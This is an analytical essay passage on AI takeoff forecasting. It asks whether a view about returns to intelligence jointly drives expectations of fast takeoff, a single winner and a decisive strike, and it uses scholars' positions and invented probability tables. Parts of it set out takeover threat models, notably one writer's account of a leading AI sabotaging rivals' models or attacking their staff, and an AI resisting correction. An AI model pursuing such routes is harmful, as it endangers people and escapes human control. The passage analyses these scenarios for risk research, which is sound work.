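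Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that fast thinkers would have to wait for slow equipment. He grants that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be short of telescope time. But he points out that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main limit, the laboratories would keep it running, as observatories do. This is good evidence that thinking limits most research today, but weaker evidence about a world with a thousand times as much thinking, where laboratories would soon run all night and equipment could become the limit.

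Another objection, raised by a participant in an online debate about these ideas, is that people owe their power over other animals mainly to language and accumulated knowledge. Hunter-gatherers had brains similar to those of modern people but were much less powerful. The first AIs would enter a world where people already cooperate and share knowledge, so a slightly cleverer AI might have no great advantage. Someone else replied that AIs might have an advantage as large as language. Copies of one AI can learn directly from one another's experience, which people cannot do.

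*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement of the models from faster change in society, which depends on people deploying and adopting them. It suggests that better AI probably won't remove the barriers to deployment and adoption as easily as people often assume. Both could be right if the leader needed only a few inventions, because a new weapon might require one factory, while a new economy would require millions of people to change how they work.

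Beren Millidge considers how a leading AI could turn intelligence into control in the few months before its rivals caught up. It could attack the rivals' computers and delete or quietly damage their models, which might be quick. He guesses that a biological attack on the rivals' staff could take weeks to months to prepare. Winning political power would probably take too long because elections are years apart, and he doubts that even a very successful company could make enough money in a few months to buy up all the computing power. The quickest routes therefore involve sabotage or violence. On this account, a short lead would make a decisive strike more important to an AI that wanted to rule alone, because it wouldn't have time to win by trade or persuasion.

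### One large mind or many

In 1999 Kasparov played an online chess game against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky estimates that the voters had about 10,000 times as many connections between brain cells as Kasparov. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but they could combine their ideas only through discussion and votes. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.

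He thinks science has the same problem. The number of scientists has grown enormously since 1970, but as far as he can judge, progress hasn't sped up to match. People have to explain their ideas in words, every new scientist needs years of education, and institutions ignore some useful work. Given all this waste, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with all of human science.

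This argument is about people, and it is much weaker evidence about whether one AI would beat many AIs. Copies of a trained AI need no schooling and might exchange much more than words, so a thousand AIs from ten companies might work together far better than a thousand people. The advantage of size would matter most if each company kept its discoveries to itself.

Yudkowsky treats sharing as one of the main differences between a takeoff in one project and a takeoff across the whole economy. If AIs have very different designs, an improvement to one will be useless to the others, and a leader can pull away. If they have similar designs, they can sell or swap improvements. In 2013 he leaned towards a takeoff in one project, mostly because he expected the returns to be large enough to outweigh most other factors. The variety of approaches to AI was a lesser reason, and he thought Hanson had a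 reasonable argument that it would shrink. Hanson was right about this. Nearly all the leading language models of the 2020s use versions of one design, the transformer, and a method that works for one company often works for its rivals. Companies can still keep new methods secret, but differences in design are now a weaker reason to expect a single winner. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main reason, the size of the returns.

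### Weak returns and many winners

Some people doubt there will be an explosion at all. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, so research needs more and more effort to maintain the same rate of progress. He also points out that enormous growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

Ideas are getting harder to find in AI research too, but that doesn't rule out an explosion by itself. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every year and software doubles 1.4 times a year. Steady progress takes ever more researchers, so ideas are getting harder to find. Yet r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of researchers, is 1.4, so progress would speed up if AI did the research instead. To rule out an explosion, ideas would have to become harder to find fast enough to bring r below 1.

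The point about chess depends on whether progress is measured by Elo rating or by the odds of winning. Every extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither measure is correct in general, and anyone estimating how much power an AI would gain has to decide which is closer to the contest that matters.

Millidge also leans towards weak returns, but he draws a much wider conclusion from them. He notes that each equal reduction in a language model's errors requires multiplying its resources by a roughly constant factor. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the field has grown very quickly, which he takes as another sign of diminishing returns. Like Thorstad's argument about ideas, this steady progress is consistent with an r above or below 1.

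Millidge's points about time are stronger. Early writers imagined AIs thinking at the speed of computer chips, which perform billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. In a close race, a leader might complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals caught up. Davidson and Houlden answer part of this by letting their simulated company use some of its software gains to shorten its training runs, and their results hardly change. But their simulations begin with an AI that has already made research several times faster, and Millidge asks how quickly a company could get that far ahead.

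Millidge argues that because the returns to intelligence are weak, no AI would improve quickly enough to leave the others behind. The leader might be able to beat any one rival, but the others could combine against it, as players do in strategy games when one empire grows too large. He therefore expects several AIs to share power. He relies mainly on this view of intelligence to conclude that there will be no runaway growth, no single winner, and no strike strong enough to defeat everyone else. He holds the conclusion tentatively, and he also assumes that the race is close and that the rivals are willing to cooperate.

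Yudkowsky reaches the opposite result by assuming very high returns. He imagines an AI finding a simple trick that gives it superintelligence and advanced molecular machines five seconds later. The next project would almost certainly not find the trick in those same five seconds, so the first AI would win, and it would have no reason to sell its discovery. He doesn't think this case is plausible, but he uses it to argue that large enough returns produce a single winner almost "regardless of other variables".

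The published estimates fall between these two cases. Millidge says that a leader can pull away only if its ability doubles in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. In the middle case from Davidson and Houlden's model, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days. If the nearest rival were seven weeks behind, the leader's software would double four or five times before the rival's began to, making it about 20 times as good. That would be equivalent to having 20 times as many AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments, so the leader's research would be only about two and a half times as fast. This lead might be enough for an attack on the rival's computers, but probably not to outgrow the rival, which would go through the same doublings seven weeks later.

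## What the mixed views show about a common cause

Yudkowsky and Millidge disagree about how much can be gained from better thinking, but each derives most of his other expectations from his answer. If everyone reasoned this way, a person's view of intelligence would be a common cause of their other beliefs about takeoff.

A common cause makes several things more likely at once. A hard frost, for example, causes both burst pipes and late trains. Hearing that the trains are late should make burst pipes seem more likely to someone who doesn't know about the frost, but not to someone who does. Similarly, evidence of a fast takeoff should make a single winner seem more likely to someone who is unsure how much extra thinking helps, but not to someone who already knows.

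When people say that one view of intelligence drives the three claims, they could mean that it entails them, so that anyone who accepts the view but doubts a single winner has made a mistake. They could also mean only that it makes each claim more probable, or that it is one input among several. In that last case, two people could agree completely about intelligence and still expect different outcomes because they disagree about spies or computer security.

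### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 40% chance that more thinking brings very large gains. If it does, a fast takeoff and a single winner each have a 70% chance. If it doesn't, a fast takeoff has a 15% chance and a single winner 20%. Suppose also that speed and the number of winners have no other connection.

The probability of both is then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.214. The table gives all four combinations.

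| | Single winner | Several winners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 21.4% | 15.6% | 37% |
| Slow takeoff | 18.6% | 44.4% | 63% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

If speed and the number of winners were independent, the probability of both a fast takeoff and a single winner would be only 14.8% (0.37 × 0.40). But learning that the takeoff would be fast should raise the probability of a single winner from 40% to about 58%, so the common cause is strong.

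Even so, the chance that exactly one of the two claims is true is 34.2%. Such mixed outcomes are more likely if thinking brings large gains (42%) than if it doesn't (29%), because each claim has a 70% chance of being true in the first case, which is closer to even than the 15% and 20% chances in the second. So a person can accept the view of intelligence, reason correctly from it and still give mixed outcomes a substantial probability.

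Adding the third claim spreads the probability over more combinations. If a decisive strike is 60% likely when thinking yields large gains and 10% likely when it doesn't, all three claims are true about 12% of the time and none of them about 38%. The other 50% is split among the six mixed combinations.

### What one counterexample refutes

A single coherent mixed view is enough to refute the claim that the view of intelligence entails a fast takeoff, a single winner and a decisive strike, provided that the mixed view accepts that view of intelligence. Hanson's view doesn't count because he rejects it, so his position can't show what follows from accepting it.

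Christiano's view does count if the view of intelligence means that AI can greatly speed up its own improvement. He thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still expects many projects to share the gains. *The polarity problem* gives a more formal example. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that every AGI can and will improve itself, and that the survivors will eventually become superintelligent, but their model allows either one or several to survive.

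Someone who believes in entailment could respond by adopting a stronger view of intelligence. A single winner does follow in Yudkowsky's five-second case, but he doesn't think that case is plausible. If the case had a 2% probability, the fact that a single winner was certain to follow from it would matter only 2% of the time.

A counterexample doesn't refute the weaker claim about probability, just as one pipe surviving a frost doesn't show that frost is harmless to pipes. Counting published mixed views doesn't help either, because writers have more reason to describe an unusual combination than to repeat the familiar one. It would be more useful to ask many forecasters about returns to intelligence, speed, a single winner and a decisive strike, and then compare those who agree about the returns. If their answers about speed still predicted their answers about a single winner, something besides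 returns to intelligence would have to connect the two.

### Coherent views and unfinished ones

A view can seem coherent because nobody has noticed a contradiction in it. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a slow takeoff with a single winner looked coherent until he found a flaw, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The repaired argument is coherent, but it works only if the leader finds nearly all its new ideas itself. Anyone who had used the original as a counterexample would have been right that a slow takeoff can produce a single winner, but wrong about how easily that could happen.

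A useful test of a mixed view is whether it explains why the claim it rejects doesn't follow from the claims it accepts. Christiano rejects a sudden jump because he expects people to build and use slightly weaker AI first. Drexler rejects the need for a self-improving agent because developers could get the same research from separate services.

Critch's flash economy meets this test only in part, because he doesn't explain why the leading system settles for a third of the planet. The scenario doesn't contradict itself, though, and someone might supply the missing explanation, for instance by supposing that war would do the leader great harm. A fast takeoff with one winner and no strike needs more explanation. Its defender would have to say how a system could gain control of the future without ever making a decisive move against its rivals, and what would keep it from making one later.

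### Which disagreements about thinking matter

The four questions about returns to intelligence from the previous section can show where the positions differ. Several of these writers never addressed the questions in these terms, so some answers are inferred from their arguments.

| Position | Does AI research speed itself up? | Is there much room above human ability? | Does better thinking buy power? | Does one large mind beat many? |
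|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, sharply | Yes | Yes, quickly | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, after his correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it finds most of its ideas alone |
| Christiano | Yes, after a gradual start | Yes | Yes, but not enough for one small project | No |
| Critch's flash economy | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through trade and production | No, because good methods spread |
| Drexler | Yes, across many services | Yes | Less against rivals with similar AI | No |
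| Hanson | Across the economy, but little within one project | Yes | Little for one project | No |
| Millidge | Only weakly | Unclear | Enough to beat one rival, but not all of them | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Makes little difference | Enough to replace people in almost every role | Not needed, since institutions stop needing people | Makes little difference |

Nearly everyone in the table thinks AI could go far beyond human ability, so they differ on this more with outside sceptics than with one another. Hanson and Millidge disagree with most of the others about whether AI research speeds itself up, but Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on it. Views on whether one large mind beats many come closest to predicting who expects a single winner. The question about power matters most for a decisive strike. Drexler and Millidge both doubt that one AI could defeat everyone else, although they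 disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends little on the answers to three of the questions, so evidence about explosive self-improvement would change how fast the decline they describe happens more than why it happens.

None of the four questions explains why Yudkowsky expects a jump and Christiano doesn't. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, separates an intelligence explosion from a jump without self-improvement. It lists both men as expecting the explosion, but only Yudkowsky as expecting the jump.

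The MTAIR team describes several ways such a jump could happen. Very few breakthroughs might remain, so that the last one covers a large part of the distance. The last piece might be a missing gear that makes all the others work, as with Hanson's copied brains. Or so many spare computers might be available that developers could quickly expand the first human-level system. The first two concern the last steps before human-level AI, while the third matters just after it arrives. None of these jumps requires AI to improve itself, so a person could accept or reject any of them regardless of their view of self-improvement.

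How sudden a jump looks also depends on what people measure. In one of the MTAIR team's examples, a language model's accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% with ten times as much computing power, which fits the earlier trend. But the older model can do little more than write news articles, while the newer one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Economic value therefore makes a huge jump that the test score doesn't show. The team mostly treats intelligence, ability and usefulness as one quantity, and says this is a simplification.

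A more ambitious candidate for the common cause comes from *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which suggests that one principle might underlie all general intelligence, and that this idea divides Yudkowsky and people close to him from most AI researchers. It compares the principle to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough time and memory. A simple calculator lacks this property, but can gain it through small additions that let it store results and use them to choose its next step.

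If general intelligence were like this, AI might seem limited until it had the whole principle and then suddenly become good at research, strategy and everything else. That would support predictions of a jump, an advantage for whoever made it first, and a decisive strike. According to the essay, Yudkowsky might not accept this description of the disagreement.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, not a unified capacity. On this view, an AI can be superhuman in one area and worse than people in another, and even within one area it can combine brilliant work with mistakes that few people would make. Such an AI could be excellent at AI research but poor at the deception and planning that a takeover needs. A fast takeoff and a decisive strike would then have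 different causes, and evidence for one would be much weaker evidence for the other.

### Diagrams of the arguments

Several researchers have drawn the arguments about AI risk as networks of connected hypotheses. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which show the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. A fault tree suits the familiar takeover story because the story requires a fast takeoff, a single winner and a strike. But multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of all three only if the events are independent. In the invented example, multiplying gives about 4%, but the correct figure is 12%.

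Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, use arrows more loosely, to show evidence that favours one hypothesis over another rather than logical implication. They tell readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagree with the reasoning written next to it. They treat a jump to human-level AI and a jump beyond it as separate hypotheses. They also ask whether one self-improving system is more likely than research automated across many systems.

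No item on their list is a general claim about how much intelligence can achieve. One of the broadest is "convergent rationality", the idea that any sufficiently capable AI ends up behaving like a rational agent pursuing its objective. If true, it would make a strike more likely, but it wouldn't determine how fast AI improves or how many systems share the lead.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model that builds on Cottier and Shah's diagram and can use probabilities. It comes closest to including a common cause. Four judgments about intelligence affect much of the part about takeoff:

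- how hard it is to improve AI at around human level
- whether improvement then becomes rapidly harder
- whether there is a limit not far above human ability
- whether progress depends mainly on earlier intelligence or on something outside it, such as physical processes that nobody can speed up

Someone could answer these four questions in many combinations, so even here the view of intelligence isn't a single belief. The model also links speed to the number of winners in a second way, because faster progress makes it harder for rivals to catch up by imitation and more profitable to keep discoveries secret. So even someone certain about all four judgments should change their mind about a single winner if they learn that takeoff will be fast.

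To add this link to the invented example, suppose that if thinking pays well, the probability of a single winner is 80% after a fast takeoff and about 47% after a slow one, which still averages 70%. The chance that both claims are true then rises from 21.4% to 24.2%. The chance of a mixed outcome, where exactly one is true, falls from 34.2% but is still 28.6%.

*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a later part of the same project, separates two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single AI or a coalition, possibly including people, gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, nobody does, and AI systems gradually gain influence in many places until people lose control. The second kind could happen even if all three claims are false.

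Researchers have since tried to extract such structures from what people write and say. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system that turns written arguments into probabilistic models. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks people's opinions about AI risk into premises and looks for the disagreements that lead to the others. It identifies two such disagreements between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, over whether the arguments for existential risk make testable claims and whether those arguments contradict themselves. Neither is directly about returns to intelligence. People may not give their deepest reasons in public, but this is some evidence against tracing every dispute about AI risk to one belief about intelligence.

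### Inputs that are not about intelligence

One reader of Cottier and Shah's post noticed that nearly all their hypotheses were technical and suggested adding others, such as whether AI researchers would be careful by default. At least four non-technical factors like this one affect the three claims.

| Input | One possibility | Another possibility | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Rivals copy new methods within weeks | The leader keeps them secret for a year | The number of winners |
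| Offence and defence | Defences are ready before attacks | Attacks are ready first | The number of winners and whether a strike succeeds |
| Coordination | Governments agree to stop a dangerous project | Each government races ahead | Whether anyone prevents a strike or a gradual loss of control |
| How society is organised | People still run power stations and armies | AI already runs them | Whether AI needs a strike at all |

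These inputs, such as whether the leader's methods leak, can matter as much as the view of intelligence. Suppose more thinking does bring large gains, and the probability of a single winner is 95% if the leader's methods stay secret and 45% if they leak. If a leak is as likely as not, the average is 70%. The estimates with and without a leak differ by 50 percentage points, as do the estimates with and without large gains from thinking in the original example (70% against 20%).

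A government could also create a single leader on purpose, by concentrating most of the world's research effort in one project like the wartime Manhattan Project. The MTAIR team treats this possibility separately from the question of whether advanced AI would spread by default. A government could set up such a project even if the returns to intelligence were modest, for example because it feared a rival country.

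Still, a person's view of intelligence can influence their view of these inputs, including leaks and races, though it isn't evidence of whether a particular company has a spy. A company has more reason to hide a discovery if using it will quickly lead to the next one, and a government has more reason to race if it thinks the winner will get everything. The MTAIR team also suggests that an AI that resists correction might be more willing to eliminate weaker rivals.

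### Do the mixed views turn back into the standard one?

Someone who holds the standard view could accept all of this and reply that the mixed views describe only the early stages. Continuous growth would eventually become an explosion, one of the near-equal projects would pull ahead and win, and any remaining systems would agree among themselves and act as one power. On this account, Christiano, Critch and Drexler describe different routes to the world that Yudkowsky expects.

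The part about growth is the strongest, since Christiano himself expects an explosion. But what follows would depend on the state of the world when the explosion begins. If AI already ran the factories and armies, people might have lost control before then, and no system would need a sudden strike. If people had used weaker AI to repair their computer systems, a strike might fail. A later explosion also doesn't guarantee a single winner. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows for progress that speeds up equally for every project.

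Whether nearly equal competitors pull apart depends less on an intelligence explosion than the reply implies. A lead in ability can grow while the lead in time stays the same, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model the length of the takeoff cancels out. Larsen's argument that small leads grow is strongest if the leader can also hoard chips or secrets, and whether it can depends on more than the view of intelligence.

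The claim that several AIs would act as one supports the view that they would be as dangerous as a single AI more strongly than the view that only one power would remain, because AIs could shut people out without sharing a goal.

The last two parts describe two ways to end up with a single power, a victory by one system or a merger. If each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would happen 75% of the time. So a critic who shows that each is uncertain hasn't shown that a single power is unlikely.

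However, they have opposite effects on the common cause. Larsen expects several leaders to last mainly if AI research doesn't set off an intelligence explosion. If he is right, a single winner becomes more likely where more thinking brings large gains. In the invented example, raising that probability from 70% to 90% gives a 27% chance of a fast takeoff with a single winner, compared with about 18% if the two were independent. The link is stronger than before, but there is still a 31% chance that exactly one of the claims is true.

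A merger could happen whether takeoff was fast or slow, and Dai's argument for it doesn't depend on a rapid explosion. Suppose the possibility of a merger raises the probability of a single power from 20% to 60% where more thinking brings little gain, and leaves it at 70% where more thinking brings large gains. A fast takeoff and a single power then occur together 25% of the time, compared with about 24% if they were independent, so the correlation almost disappears. Someone who thinks that AIs would merge in any case can therefore expect a single power whatever their view of intelligence.
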